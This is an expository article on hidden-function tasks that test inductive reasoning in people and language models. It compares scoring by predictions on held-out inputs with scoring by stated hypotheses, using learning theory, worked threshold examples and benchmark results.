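# Testing whether a model has worked out a hidden function: stated hypotheses versus test-case predictions

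## Hidden-function tasks and the answers a grader can collect

A hidden-function task tests inductive reasoning, which is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. A tester picks a secret function and shows a person or an AI model some inputs with their outputs. The solver has to work out the function. Psychologists have long used these tasks to study how people form and abandon hypotheses. AI researchers now give them to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, partly because a model is less likely to have memorised a newly invented rule than the strategy of a well-known game.

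The tester also has to decide what counts as success. Most testers ask the model to predict the function's output on inputs it has not seen. Another option is to ask it to write the function down as a program, a formula or a sentence. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other, so what a score shows about its grasp of the function depends on which answer the grader collected.

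Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, give a definition that fits most versions of the task. The hidden function f maps a set of allowed inputs X to a set of outputs Y. In an exploration stage, the model submits T inputs, one per turn. It sees f(x) after each and uses everything it has seen so far to choose the next. In an evaluation stage, the model predicts the outputs for K held-out inputs, which are inputs it did not try. Its test-case score is the share of these it predicts correctly.

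Yin and colleagues set the budget, T, at 10 or 20 turns. *InteractBench* (2026) is a set of competitive-programming problems in which a solver must query a program about hidden data. Its budget can limit queries, rounds or calls to the grader.

A task with an exploration stage is interactive. In a passive task, the tester chooses all the examples. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical passive problem with four pairs of lists, including [5, 9] → [9, 5] and [3, 3, 4] → [4, 3, 3]. The function swaps the first and last elements.

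### A running example

Take the function f(x) = 1 if x is greater than 58, and 0 otherwise. The rule comes from BBQ-Bench, an interactive benchmark by Wu, Zhang and Zhang. To keep the counting easy, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and the model already knows that the function gives 1 above some whole number t, also from 0 to 99, and 0 otherwise. That makes 100 candidates. A good first query is 50, because half the candidates give 1 there and half give 0.

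| Query | Output | Thresholds still possible | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0 to 99 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 to 99 | 50 |
| 75 | 1 | 50 to 74 | 25 |
| 62 | 1 | 50 to 61 | 12 |
| 56 | 0 | 56 to 61 | 6 |
| 59 | 1 | 56 to 58 | 3 |
| 57 | 0 | 57 to 58 | 2 |
| 58 | 0 | 58 | 1 |

The version space is the set of allowed hypotheses that fit every example seen so far. Mitchell (1977) presented the idea in *Version Spaces*, alongside a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Each new example permanently eliminates the hypotheses that don't fit it, so a single false output eliminates the correct rule. Hidden-function tasks mostly avoid this problem because a program computes the outputs.

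A hidden function is identifiable when the examples leave only one function in the version space. Formulas that give the same output on every allowed input are behaviourally equivalent and count as one function. For example, "x > 58" and "x ≥ 59" are equivalent if only whole numbers are allowed, but would not be if 58.5 were also allowed, because only the first is true there.

Mitchell's textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, gives a larger example. It defines a language for describing the days on which a man enjoys his favourite water sport. The language has 5,120 distinct expressions, but these represent only 973 different functions. Four example days cut the 973 functions to six, and a well-chosen fifth would cut the six to three.

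Seven queries is also the most that a careful solver needs in the threshold example. A query with a yes-or-no answer can at best guarantee to halve the version space, so the number required is the base-2 logarithm of its size, rounded up, and log₂ 100 is about 6.6. If no input splits the candidates evenly, the solver may need more. Functions with richer outputs can take fewer queries. If the output is known to be a fixed weighted sum of three numbers, three queries are enough to find all three weights. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, used the same method as the table on the threshold function. Once it had detected that the outputs moved in only one direction, it binary-searched for the cut-off.

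A passive solver depends on luck, because its examples determine the threshold if and only if they include both f(58) = 0 and f(59) = 1. If the tester draws 20 of the 100 inputs at random, the chance of including both is about 4 per cent, and it takes 71 draws to raise it above one half. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the general result for threshold functions: where a passive learner uses m labelled examples, binary search reaches the same error rate with log₂(m) + 1. So a model may fail a passive task because its examples didn't determine the function, while failure on an interactive task may be due to the model's own poor questions.

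A model can predict well without fully identifying the function. After the fifth query in the table, three thresholds remain (56, 57 and 58), and they give different outputs only for the inputs 57 and 58. A model that settled on any of the three would get the other 98 outputs right.

### Why examples alone never settle it

All of this depended on the assumption that the function is a threshold rule. Without that assumption, any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each number from 0 to 99 is possible, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Seven queries fix seven outputs and leave 2⁹³ candidates, or about 10²⁸. On any input the model has not tried, exactly half of these give 1 and half give 0, because each has a counterpart that differs from it only at that input. A vote among the remaining candidates is therefore useless for predicting the output. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*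 states that a learner without prior assumptions "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". The model can identify the function only by querying all 100 inputs, which leaves no outputs to predict.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this difficulty its best-known form with an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two hypotheses give different colours for emeralds dug up after that date. Goodman argued that whether grue seems contrived and complicated depends on the vocabulary one starts from, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". The threshold example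 has grue-like rivals too, such as "greater than 58, except that 83 gives 0", which fits all seven queries in the table.

So something other than the examples has to limit the hypotheses. A tester can declare a family of functions, as above, or trust that the solver shares the tester's sense of what a simple rule looks like. If the solver doesn't share it, the solver may settle on an unintended rule that fits every example.

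### What a grader can ask for

Once the model has finished exploring, the grader can ask it for predictions. In the threshold example, the grader would ask for f(12), f(58) and f(90) and check the replies against the true outputs. Besides inferring a rule, the model must apply it correctly to each input, which is trivial for a threshold and laborious for a cipher. It does not have to state the rule in a form that someone else could read.

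A grader who wants to see the rule can ask for a stated hypothesis, the model's explicit account of the function. If the hypothesis is code or a formula, such as a one-line program that returns 1 when x > 58, a computer can run it on as many inputs as the grader likes. However, writing it requires skill at programming or algebra. In *Mystery Functions* (Huang, 2020), students at two American universities queried functions through a web page. Huang considered having them submit code but decided against it, partly to include people who had never programmed.

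Huang asked instead for a guess in the student's own words, followed by a quiz of three predictions. To write a plain-language rule ("it gives 1 for every number above 58"), a student must describe the function precisely enough for a reader to recover it. These rules also take more work to grade, because correct descriptions can look very different. For the function x(x − 1)/2, Huang's marking scheme had to cover students who gave the formula, described a running sum, recognised the triangular numbers or explained how to get each output from the one before. Huang marked the guesses by hand on a four-point scale.

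A tester can also have the model use what it has learned, instead of asking for predictions or a stated hypothesis. In one of the six task types that Yin and colleagues built, the hidden function is an opponent's fixed strategy in a game, and the model is scored on how close it comes to the best possible result against that opponent. This also requires planning, so a model could work out the strategy and still score poorly.

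### From Wason's triples to language models

In the best-known early version of the task, participants had to state the rule itself. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. He added that the rule concerned a relation between the numbers and not their absolute size, which ruled out many hypotheses at the start. The students wrote down further sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set Wason told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident of it. Each session ran until the student found the rule, gave up or passed 45 minutes, even if the student had announced a wrong rule.

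The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 students had it right at their first announcement. The task is hard because the obvious guesses, such as "numbers going up in twos", are special cases of the true rule. A student who believes in twos and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that it conforms, and can keep trying similar sets without learning that the guess is wrong. A set like 1, 2, 3 would help because it breaks the guess but still fits the rule. The students who were right first time had tried eight sets on average before announcing, against fewer than four for those whose first announcement was wrong, and a far larger share of their sets were inconsistent with the reasons they had written down.

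Testing cases one expects to fit can be useful. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on the Wason task, which noted that such a test can refute a guess when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. But Wason had picked a rule that was broader than almost anything his students would think of.

Three students, on learning that their rule was wrong, also announced the same rule again in different words. One first said that the second number was double the first and the third was triple the first. After more tests, the student said that the second number was double the first and two-thirds of the third. Wason thought such students had probably kept the same concept and only reworded it. He connected this with earlier findings that people can use a concept accurately before they can describe it correctly.

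Chen and colleagues list ARC, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, and Joshua Rule's List Functions, from 2020, among the benchmarks that later became standard in AI. Both are passive and collect outputs. In an ARC problem, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must produce the output grid for a new input. The List Functions problems do the same with lists of numbers. The grader only has to compare the answer with the correct output, not interpret a description.

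The interactive tests for language models are more recent, and they differ in what they collect. ORACLE, a benchmark that Yin and colleagues released in August 2025, mostly scores predictions. It has 96 hidden functions, including ciphers, logic circuits and mechanical systems. Of the 19 models in the first round, OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring over 70 per cent on most of the easy functions and about 40 per cent on most of the hard ones. Newer models have since overtaken it. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor query planning, which they saw in all the models.

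Jhaveri and colleagues returned to Wason's format in April 2026. The model starts with three numbers that fit four different rules, including the hidden one. It then alternates between stating a guess in words and testing a new set of numbers, for up to 45 turns. Another language model, called an LLM judge, decides whether a guess matches the hidden rule. With Wason's plain instructions, success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model answering without written reasoning, to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are now old models. Prompting the models to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent.

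Little can be concluded from the near match between Gemini's 73 per cent and the proportion of Wason's students who eventually found the rule (21 out of 29), because the tasks differed. The models faced a range of rules and had to guess on every turn, and a single correct guess counted as success even if the model dropped it on the next turn. Wason's students worked on one rule and stated a guess only when they felt sure.

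## Why predicting a function and stating it are different problems

Blum and Blum (1973), in *Inductive inference*, wanted a mathematical model of both predicting the next whole number from the first few, as on an IQ test, and finding a law that explains a growing body of experimental results, as a physicist does. Whether stating a function is harder than predicting its values depends on the ground rules. Stating seems harder, because anyone who has the law can work out the next result, but there are families of functions that a learner can state and not predict, as well as families that it can predict and not state.

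### Learning with no deadline

E. Mark Gold set up the basic model in the 1960s. The hidden function f turns whole numbers into whole numbers, and some computer program computes it. The learner, also a program, receives f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on without end, and gives an answer after each value. It succeeds if its answers are right from some point on, however late. The theory is about whether one learner can handle every function in a class, because any single function is trivial to learn. A learner can ignore the data and always answer with that function's program.

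Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, compare several criteria of success:

- Ex, short for "explain": the learner outputs programs, and eventually settles on a single program that computes f.
- Bc, for "behaviourally correct": the learner outputs programs, and from some point on they all compute f, but it may go on switching between behaviourally equivalent ones for ever.
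- NV, for "next value": the learner predicts the next output and makes only finitely many errors. It must also give some prediction for every finite list of numbers, including lists that no function in the class would produce.

There are two looser versions of NV. In NV′ the predictor has to answer only on data from functions in the class. In NV″ it may also fail to answer a finite number of times on those functions, by running for ever. If each name stands for the collection of classes that some learner can handle under that criterion, the results line up as follows:

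NV ⊂ NV′ ⊂ Ex ⊂ Bc = NV″

A ⊂ B means that B contains everything in A and something more. So a learner that outputs programs can handle every case that a predictor that must always answer can, and others too. If the learner may keep changing its program, it can handle exactly the same cases as the most lenient kind of predictor. Podnieks (1974), in *Comparing various concepts of function prediction. Part 1*, had already placed prediction and program-writing in one hierarchy.

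Much of this follows from two conversions. Running a stated program on the next input gives a prediction. A predictor can be turned into a program that copies in the values seen so far and then continues with the predictor's output, treating each prediction as data. If the values are 5, 3, 7, 7, 7 and so on for ever, a predictor that always repeats the last value makes its last error at the first 7, so the program "give 5, 3, 7, then keep repeating the previous value" is correct. A learner that builds a new program only after a prediction error will eventually stop changing its program, which is why NV′ lies inside Ex. This method fails with an NV″ predictor because the learner can't tell whether an answer is slow or will never come.

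### Why having to answer is a handicap

A function f is self-describing if its first value, f(0), is the number of a program that computes f, on some fixed numbering of all programs. To state such a function, the learner only has to read f(0) and output it. Predicting its values is harder. The learner could run program f(0) on the next input, but an NV predictor has to answer on every list of numbers, and some lists begin with the number of a program that never stops. No general method can detect all such programs in advance.

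Every predictor that always answers fails on some self-describing function. Given such a predictor, we can write a program that outputs its own number on input 0 (a standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own number). On each later input, the program works out what the predictor would guess from the values so far and outputs that guess plus one. The program always finishes because the predictor always answers. The function it computes is self-describing, and the predictor is wrong about every value after the first.

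A predictor could run program f(0) for a limited number of steps and guess if it hasn't finished. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, report a theorem of Barzdin and Freivalds on when this works. An NV predictor exists for a class exactly when there is one computable time limit, which may grow with the input, such that every function in the class has a program that meets the limit on all but finitely many inputs. The self-describing functions have no such limit.

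A learner may also be able to predict every function in a class without ever being able to commit to a final answer about which one it is seeing. This happens with the functions that are zero from some point on. A predictor that always guesses 0 makes finitely many errors on each of them. A learner can also settle on the right program for each, but it can never announce that it has finished, because another non-zero value may follow any run of zeros. With self-describing functions, it can announce its final answer after one value. So if "stating" a function means committing to a final answer, as it does on most tests, neither the ability to predict nor the ability to state guarantees the other. Barzdin also proved that no single learner can learn both classes, even under Bc, so success depends on what the learner may assume beforehand.

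The difference between Ex and Bc has more to do with what a grader would accept as "the same answer". *Theory LIM_BC*, a computer-checked proof, constructs functions designed to defeat every Ex learner. The construction leaves one position in a function blank and tests whether writing 0 or 1 there would make the learner change its program. If so, it writes that digit and leaves a new gap further on. If every gap eventually gets filled, the learner never settles. If one stays open, the learner settles on the same program for two functions that differ only at the gap, so it must be wrong about at least one. A Bc learner avoids this by writing a new program after every value, with all the observed values copied in. Once it has seen the value at the gap, every program it writes is correct, though each one is different. A grader who compared the programs' text would think the learner was still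 undecided, even though running them would show no errors.

### Predicting without choosing a hypothesis

A learner can predict a function's values without settling on a hypothesis. Suppose the candidates are a numbered list of functions with outputs 0 and 1. A learner that tries them in order may make n errors before reaching the nth. If it instead predicts by majority vote among the candidates that still fit, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. Barzdin and Freivalds used this idea to keep the number of errors roughly proportional to log n. However, the vote can take a very long time to compute. Podnieks (1977) proved in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* that strategies achieving the best bound, log₂ n errors, can take time doubly exponential in the number of values to predict.

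Suppose the hidden function outputs 1 for one secret number from 0 to 99 and 0 for the rest. There are 100 candidate functions, one for each possible secret number, and 99 of them output 0 on any given input. Before seeing any examples, a model can predict 0 every time and get 99 of the 100 outputs right, but it has a 1 in 100 chance of stating the function correctly. If the tester accepts only candidates, the model also can't state the rule it is using to predict, because "always 0" isn't one of them.

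### When the required form is the obstacle

Learning theorists call a learner proper if its answer must come from the same family as the hidden function, and improper if it may use another family. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) showed that this difference can matter a great deal. The paper uses a version of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the learner receives random examples from unknown distributions. For any chosen ε, the learner must output a rule that, with probability at least 1 − ε, misclassifies less than a fraction ε of the positive examples and less than ε of the negative ones. Its running time must be at most polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the hidden rule.

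Take hidden rules made of three AND-terms joined by OR, such as

(a AND b) OR (c AND d) OR (e AND f).

Pitt and Valiant proved that, unless RP = NP, no learner can efficiently learn all rules with at most three terms under all distributions if its answer must also have at most three terms. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe.

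The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle is to give each point in a network one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Each point gets a variable. For each point, a positive example sets its variable to 0 and the rest to 1. For each link, a negative example sets the variables at both ends to 0 and the rest to 1. Any valid colouring gives a formula that fits these examples. The formula has one term per colour, which joins with AND the variables of all points that do *not* have that colour, and the terms are joined with OR. A triangle with points a, b and c needs three colours, and its formula is (b AND c) OR (a AND c) OR (a AND b), which accepts every example with one 0 and rejects every example with two. Any three-term formula that fits the examples also yields a valid colouring. A fast proper learner, with ε set so low that it must classify every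 example correctly, would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. The puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast solution to it would give one for every problem in NP.

Now let the learner answer with ANDs of short OR-clauses. To convert a three-term rule, pick one variable from each term in every possible way. The rule above has two choices in each of three terms, so it becomes eight clauses, all of which must hold:

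(a OR c OR e) AND (a OR c OR f) AND (a OR d OR e) AND (a OR d OR f) AND (b OR c OR e) AND (b OR c OR f) AND (b OR d OR e) AND (b OR d OR f).

An earlier algorithm of Valiant's learns rules of this shape. It starts with every clause of up to three variables and crosses out any clause that a positive example violates. If the learner knows that the rule contains no NOTs, six variables give 41 possible clauses. A positive example with only a and b true eliminates every clause that contains neither of them. Two more examples, one with only c and d true and one with only e and f true, do the same for those pairs, leaving exactly the eight clauses. If the rule may contain NOTs, the learner starts with 232 clauses and needs more examples, but the same eight are the only ones that no positive example can violate. Even with 100 variables, the list has about 1.3 million clauses, which a computer can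 check easily.

So the examples carry enough information for a learner to predict well, but finding a three-term formula is hard. In a hard colouring puzzle, the clause learner can fit every example without revealing a colouring. Allowing an extra term may not help either, since four-term rules remain hard to learn even if the answer may have five terms. Pitt and Valiant remark that a richer choice of representation can make a difficult learning task easy.

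*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* points out that a function may be hard to learn when the answer must take one form, yet learnable when another form is allowed. It then seeks results that rule out every form a computer could evaluate efficiently, assuming that certain code-breaking problems are hard. For the families of functions it covers, the learner would still fail if it only had to make predictions and did not have to state a readable rule.

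### Measuring both abilities in bits

We can also compare predictions and stated hypotheses by the number of bits needed to transmit the observed outputs to someone who already has the inputs. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle is based on this idea, and *Finite Extrapolation* (Carette, 2004) connects the principle with the problem of continuing a finite sequence.

A prequential code (from "predictive sequential") uses predictions alone. Before each output, the predictor assigns a probability to each possible value. If it gave probability p to the value that occurs, that output takes −log₂ p bits to encode, a quantity often called the surprise. An output with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1 takes 0 bits. The total code length is the sum over all the outputs, including the early ones.

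A two-part code first transmits a hypothesis and then whatever is needed to correct its errors:

total length = length of the hypothesis + length of the corrections.

The threshold function from the previous section, which gives 1 above 58, illustrates the difference. Suppose the predictor initially gives all 100 thresholds equal probability. Its first query, 50, splits them evenly, so encoding the output takes 1 bit. The third query, 62, returns 1. Of the 25 thresholds still possible, 12 give that output, so encoding it takes log₂(25/12), or about 1.06 bits. The two-part code must specify one of the 100 thresholds, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, regardless of the number of examples. If the threshold fits every example, the code needs no corrections.

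| Outputs seen | Thresholds still possible | Prequential code (bits) | Two-part code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.00 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.06 | 6.64 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.06 | 6.64 |
| 7 | 1 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

In this example, the gap between the codes is always the base-2 logarithm of the size of the version space. It is the number of extra bits needed to name one hypothesis when several fit the outputs. After five outputs the gap is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and it is zero once only one threshold is left.

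The codes also treat mistakes differently. Suppose the function had been "greater than 58, except that 83 gives 0", and the sender had to transmit all 100 outputs. The two-part code could state the threshold in 6.64 bits and identify the exceptional input in another 6.64, plus a little more to indicate that there is one exception. That is far below the 100 bits needed to list the outputs one by one. The threshold predictor, once it has put all its probability on 58, would give the output at 83 a probability of zero, so encoding that output would take infinitely many bits. Always reserving 1 per cent of the probability for the output that the threshold rules out avoids this. The predictor then uses about 0.014 bits for each ordinary output and 6.64 bits for the exception.

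The total length of the prequential code depends on the probabilities the predictor assumes at the start, and that of the two-part code depends on the language chosen for hypotheses. If that language had a short word for Goodman's "grue", a sender could transmit a grue-like rule in few bits.

### With twenty examples instead of infinitely many

The theorems about learning in the limit don't predict how well a model will do with 20 queries. They allow any finite number of errors, so a learner that is wrong on the first million examples can still succeed. If there are only 100 possible inputs, even a predictor that gets all of them wrong has made finitely many errors. The disadvantage of having to answer every time also disappears in practice. A benchmark has to compute its hidden function whenever the model submits a query, so its functions all finish within some common time limit, and by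 Barzdin and Freivalds's theorem, a predictor that always answers can learn to predict such functions.

A language model that has written down a rule can use it to make predictions, provided it works carefully. But a model that predicts well can't turn its own predictor into a program, because it would have to copy billions of numerical parameters into its answer. It still has to find a separate, short description of the function, and it may not succeed. Even if the model could submit itself as a program, a reader would learn little about the function from it.

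Pitt and Valiant's theorem is about worst cases as the number of variables grows, and they note that their proofs establish difficulty only for particular distributions of examples. A six-variable rule is easy in either form. The theorem can't show that the answer format caused a given model to fail a given test, but it is a reason to try a second format before concluding that the model learned nothing. The risk of wrongly concluding this is greatest when a tester demands a narrow form, such as a formula with at most three terms. It is smaller when the tester accepts any program, since a program can contain the eight clauses as easily as the three terms.

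The code lengths apply directly to finite data, and they show one reason why predictions and stated hypotheses can disagree regardless of the model's skill. In the threshold example, a solver that stops after five queries will predict almost every output correctly using any threshold still consistent with the results, but if it picks one of those thresholds at random, it will state the right function only one time in three.

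## Scoring predictions on held-out inputs

A tester can score a model's predictions on held-out inputs in two ways, which *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls raw accuracy and task accuracy. Raw accuracy is the share of a function's held-out outputs that the model predicts correctly, averaged over all the functions. Task accuracy is the share of functions for which the model predicts every held-out output correctly.

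Two models with the same raw accuracy can differ widely in task accuracy. Suppose each is tested on ten functions, with ten held-out inputs per function. The first gets every output right on eight functions and every output wrong on the other two, while the second gets eight outputs right on every function. Both have a raw accuracy of 80 per cent, but their task accuracies are 80 per cent and zero. On MiniSCAN, where the solver has to translate commands in a tiny invented language into sequences of actions, direct predictions by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a raw accuracy of 61.7 per cent and a task accuracy of zero. On the List Functions problems, the figures were 65.1 and 39.6 per cent. Qiu and colleagues prefer task accuracy because a model that has found the rule should get all the outputs right. They take the gap as a sign that GPT-4 reached some correct outputs without finding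 the rule, for instance by imitating a similar example.

Scoring predictions is easy and objective, and the model's choice of words doesn't matter. Huang's students who had worked out x(x − 1)/2 would all answer 45 for the input 10, however they described the rule. The tester doesn't need to know the rule, as long as there is a record of the true outputs.

### How often a wrong hypothesis passes

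The weakness is that a wrong hypothesis may agree with the function on every input that the tester happens to draw. Let e be the hypothesis's error rate, meaning the probability that it gives the wrong output on a randomly drawn input. It passes one test with probability 1 − e. If the tester draws each input independently, it passes n tests with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

In the threshold example, where the function gives 1 above 58, a solver that stops after six queries still has two possible thresholds, 57 and 58. The wrong one, 57, gives the rule "x is at least 58", which errs only on the input 58. If the tester draws from all 100 inputs, the error rate e is 0.01, and the wrong rule passes ten tests with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. To catch it with 95 per cent probability, the tester needs enough tests, n, that 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is about 298.1, that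 takes 299 tests. When e is small, the number required is roughly 3/e.

| Share of inputs the hypothesis gets wrong | Chance of passing 5 tests | Chance of passing 10 tests | Tests needed to catch it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 2,995 |

These figures apply when the tester can draw the same input twice. With only 100 inputs, a tester who avoided repeats would need 95 tests, and might as well check all 100. Most hidden functions have too many inputs for that, so repeats are rare and the formula holds whether or not the tester avoids them.

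The tester may therefore learn very little from a perfect score on a few tests. If the solver chooses between 57 and 58 by tossing a coin, its choice has a 50 per cent chance of being right before the test. After ten correct answers, that chance rises to 1/(1 + 0.904), or about 52.5 per cent.

Yin and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a model that hasn't identified the function is "statistically guaranteed to fail a sufficiently large adaptive test". They assume that the model answers each ambiguous test correctly with some average probability below 1, so its chance of answering all of them correctly shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows. This is the formula above, and it holds in the limit as long as the tests keep including inputs where the remaining hypotheses disagree. But they add that a fairly small number of tests is enough in practice, because so many functions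 fit the examples. That would follow if models chose at random among those functions. Of the 2⁹³ functions that fit the seven threshold queries, one picked at random would pass ten tests about once in 1,024 tries. A solver looking for a simple rule is much more likely to choose one that nearly matches the true function. Yin and colleagues use between six and ten test inputs per function for four of their six task types, and a rule that errs on one input in ten passes six tests 53 per cent of the time.

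### Which inputs to draw

The error rate depends on the range of inputs the tester samples. If the tester draws only from the numbers 50 to 69, the rule "x is at least 58" is wrong on one input in 20, and 59 tests give a 95 per cent chance of catching the error. Tests drawn only from 0 to 49 will never catch it. If the inputs run from 0 to 999,999, the rule is wrong on one input in a million, and the tester needs about three million tests for the same chance.

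When a function rarely gives 1, a model can do well by always answering 0, as with the secret number in the previous section. If the function gives 1 on 2 per cent of inputs, such a model will pass all ten of ten random tests 82 per cent of the time. The tester can report what a constant answer would have scored, which in the threshold example is 59 per cent for "always 0". The tester can also take half of the test inputs from those that give 1, so that "always 0" scores 50 per cent. But the score then no longer estimates how often the model would be right on ordinary inputs, and a model that notices the mixture may learn something about the function from it.

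Some wrong hypotheses fail only on inputs unlike the examples. If the hidden function swaps the first and last elements of a list, the rule "reverse the list" gives the correct output for every list of up to three elements, so a tester needs longer lists to tell the two apart. Qiu and colleagues kept the examples the same but tested GPT-4 on longer lists, and on larger grids in MiniARC, a version of ARC with five-by-five grids. GPT-4's direct predictions became much less accurate. When a program applied GPT-4's stated rules instead, accuracy generally fell less, which suggests that many of those rules were general enough to cover the new inputs.

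The drop in direct predictions is harder to interpret, because a model also has more chances to make mistakes on a longer list. Testing on longer lists can also be unfair. If every example has at most three elements, reversing the list and swapping its first and last elements fit equally well, and a model that fails on longer lists has only guessed a different rule from the tester's. Qiu and colleagues left longer sequences out of their MiniSCAN tests for this reason, since 14 examples might allow several plausible interpretations.

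### Guessing and retries

A model with no hypothesis can pass by luck. If the outputs are yes or no, a model that guesses at random will get five out of five tests right with probability 1/32, or about 3 per cent. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47 per cent. This chance is the same whether one model tries 20 times or 20 models try once each and somebody reports the best result.

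Feedback makes it easier to pass by guessing. If the same five yes-or-no tests are used each time, a guesser who never repeats a failed set of answers has a 20/32 (62.5 per cent) chance of passing within 20 attempts. If the grader reveals which answers were wrong, the guesser can correct them all on the second attempt. Using outputs with many more possible values is a good defence. A random guess at a five-letter word in cipher is right about once in 11.9 million tries, so 20 attempts hardly help.

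Retries also help a model whose rule is nearly right, and richer outputs don't prevent this. A rule that is wrong for one input in ten passes ten tests 35 per cent of the time, but if the model can retry once on ten fresh inputs, its chance of passing at least once is 58 per cent.

### Results from the ORACLE benchmark

ORACLE, Yin and colleagues' August 2025 benchmark, is a large example of this kind of grading. Its exploration and evaluation stages aren't fully separate, because the model learns whether each prediction was right and can revise its hypothesis before the next. Yin and colleagues considered deleting each test from the conversation after the model answered it, which would have been a cleaner design. They decided against it because they wanted people to be able to take the benchmark too, and people would remember the earlier tests.

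Before the main test, 32 models and model settings had to score over 80 per cent on three simple functions, and 19 did. They then faced functions of six types:

- **Code:** The function is an algorithm. The model sets the input variables and asks for the values of variables at marked points in the run.
- **Circuits:** The function is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The model chooses the input bits and sees the output of every gate.
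- **Mechanics:** The model names a time and sees the coordinates of some moving objects.
- **Ciphers:** The model submits a text and sees it encrypted.
- **Puzzles:** The model queries a modified word or number puzzle and then has to find the hidden answer.
- **Games:** The model plays practice matches against a fixed strategy and then tries to beat it.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model overall. Games were tested in two settings, one with a single practice match and one with two, and neither allowed a second attempt.

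| Type | Test inputs per function | 10 queries, 1 attempt (easy / hard) | 20 queries, 2 attempts (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5, with 6 or 7 questions each | 74% / 52% | 91% / 75% |
| Circuits | 10 | 64% / 24% | 84% / 47% |
| Mechanics | 6 | 60% / 44% | 65% / 38% |
| Ciphers | 8 | 26% / 15% | 51% / 6% |
| Puzzles | 6 | 83% / 36% | 97% / 67% |
| Games | 4 matches | 64% / 41% | 72% / 35% |

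The second setting both doubles the queries and adds a second attempt, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Oddly, some of o3's scores on hard functions fell when it had more of both. On hard mechanics, it dropped only from 21 correct answers out of 48 to 18, which could easily be chance, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they did no statistical analysis. The cipher figures are even less certain, because the paper's function-by-function results for o3 have the two settings reversed.

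All-or-nothing scoring would have given o3 a lower score. With 10 queries, o3 got 9, 9, 6, 6 and 2 out of 10 predictions right on the five easy circuits. Its raw accuracy was 64 per cent, but its task accuracy was zero because it got no circuit entirely right. With 20 queries and a second attempt, it got three of the five circuits entirely right.

### Knowing the rule and still getting it wrong

A score of 9 out of 10 might come from a slightly wrong rule or from a mistake in applying the right one. Yin and colleagues found the second problem in one of the mechanical systems, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised simple harmonic motion, the regular swing of a weight on a spring, but miscalculated the coordinates. Qiu and colleagues measured the same problem in GPT-4 by changing what applied its stated rules to new inputs. Task accuracy on MiniSCAN was above 80 per cent when a parsing program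 applied GPT-4's rules, but almost zero when GPT-4 applied them itself.

The same formula applies to these slips. If a model has the right rule but slips on each input with probability s, it gets all n outputs right with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. A model that slips on one input in 20 gets a perfect score on ten tests only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a model that never slips but has a rule that is wrong on one input in 20. Under all-or-nothing scoring, adding tests therefore makes a model that has the right rule but sometimes slips more likely to fail. With the 299 tests needed to catch "x is at least 58", a model that has the true threshold but slips on one input in 100 would fail 95 per cent of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 97 per cent would let most such models pass, but the wrong rule would usually pass too.

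The pattern of errors is more informative than the total. A model that has wrongly inferred "x is at least 58" will get 58 wrong every time, whereas slips in applying a rule tend to fall on different inputs when the tester repeats the questions in a new session. Some errors have nothing to do with the rule or its application. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that if a model fails to produce all its outputs, the remaining tasks count as incorrect.

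Letting the model run code removes most slips in applying its hypothesis. It can write the hypothesis as a program, run it on the test inputs and report the results, so any remaining errors come from the hypothesis or from a bug. It can also check the program against all the examples before answering and discard it if it fails. Running code doesn't help the model choose between hypotheses that fit every example, such as when the examples have narrowed the threshold to 57 or 58.

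Yin and colleagues asked for answers as code for three mechanical systems whose motion is impractical to work out by hand, including a double pendulum. They decided against using code for the whole benchmark because a model might be able to predict the right outputs but fail to write a correct program.

### Current scores on ARC

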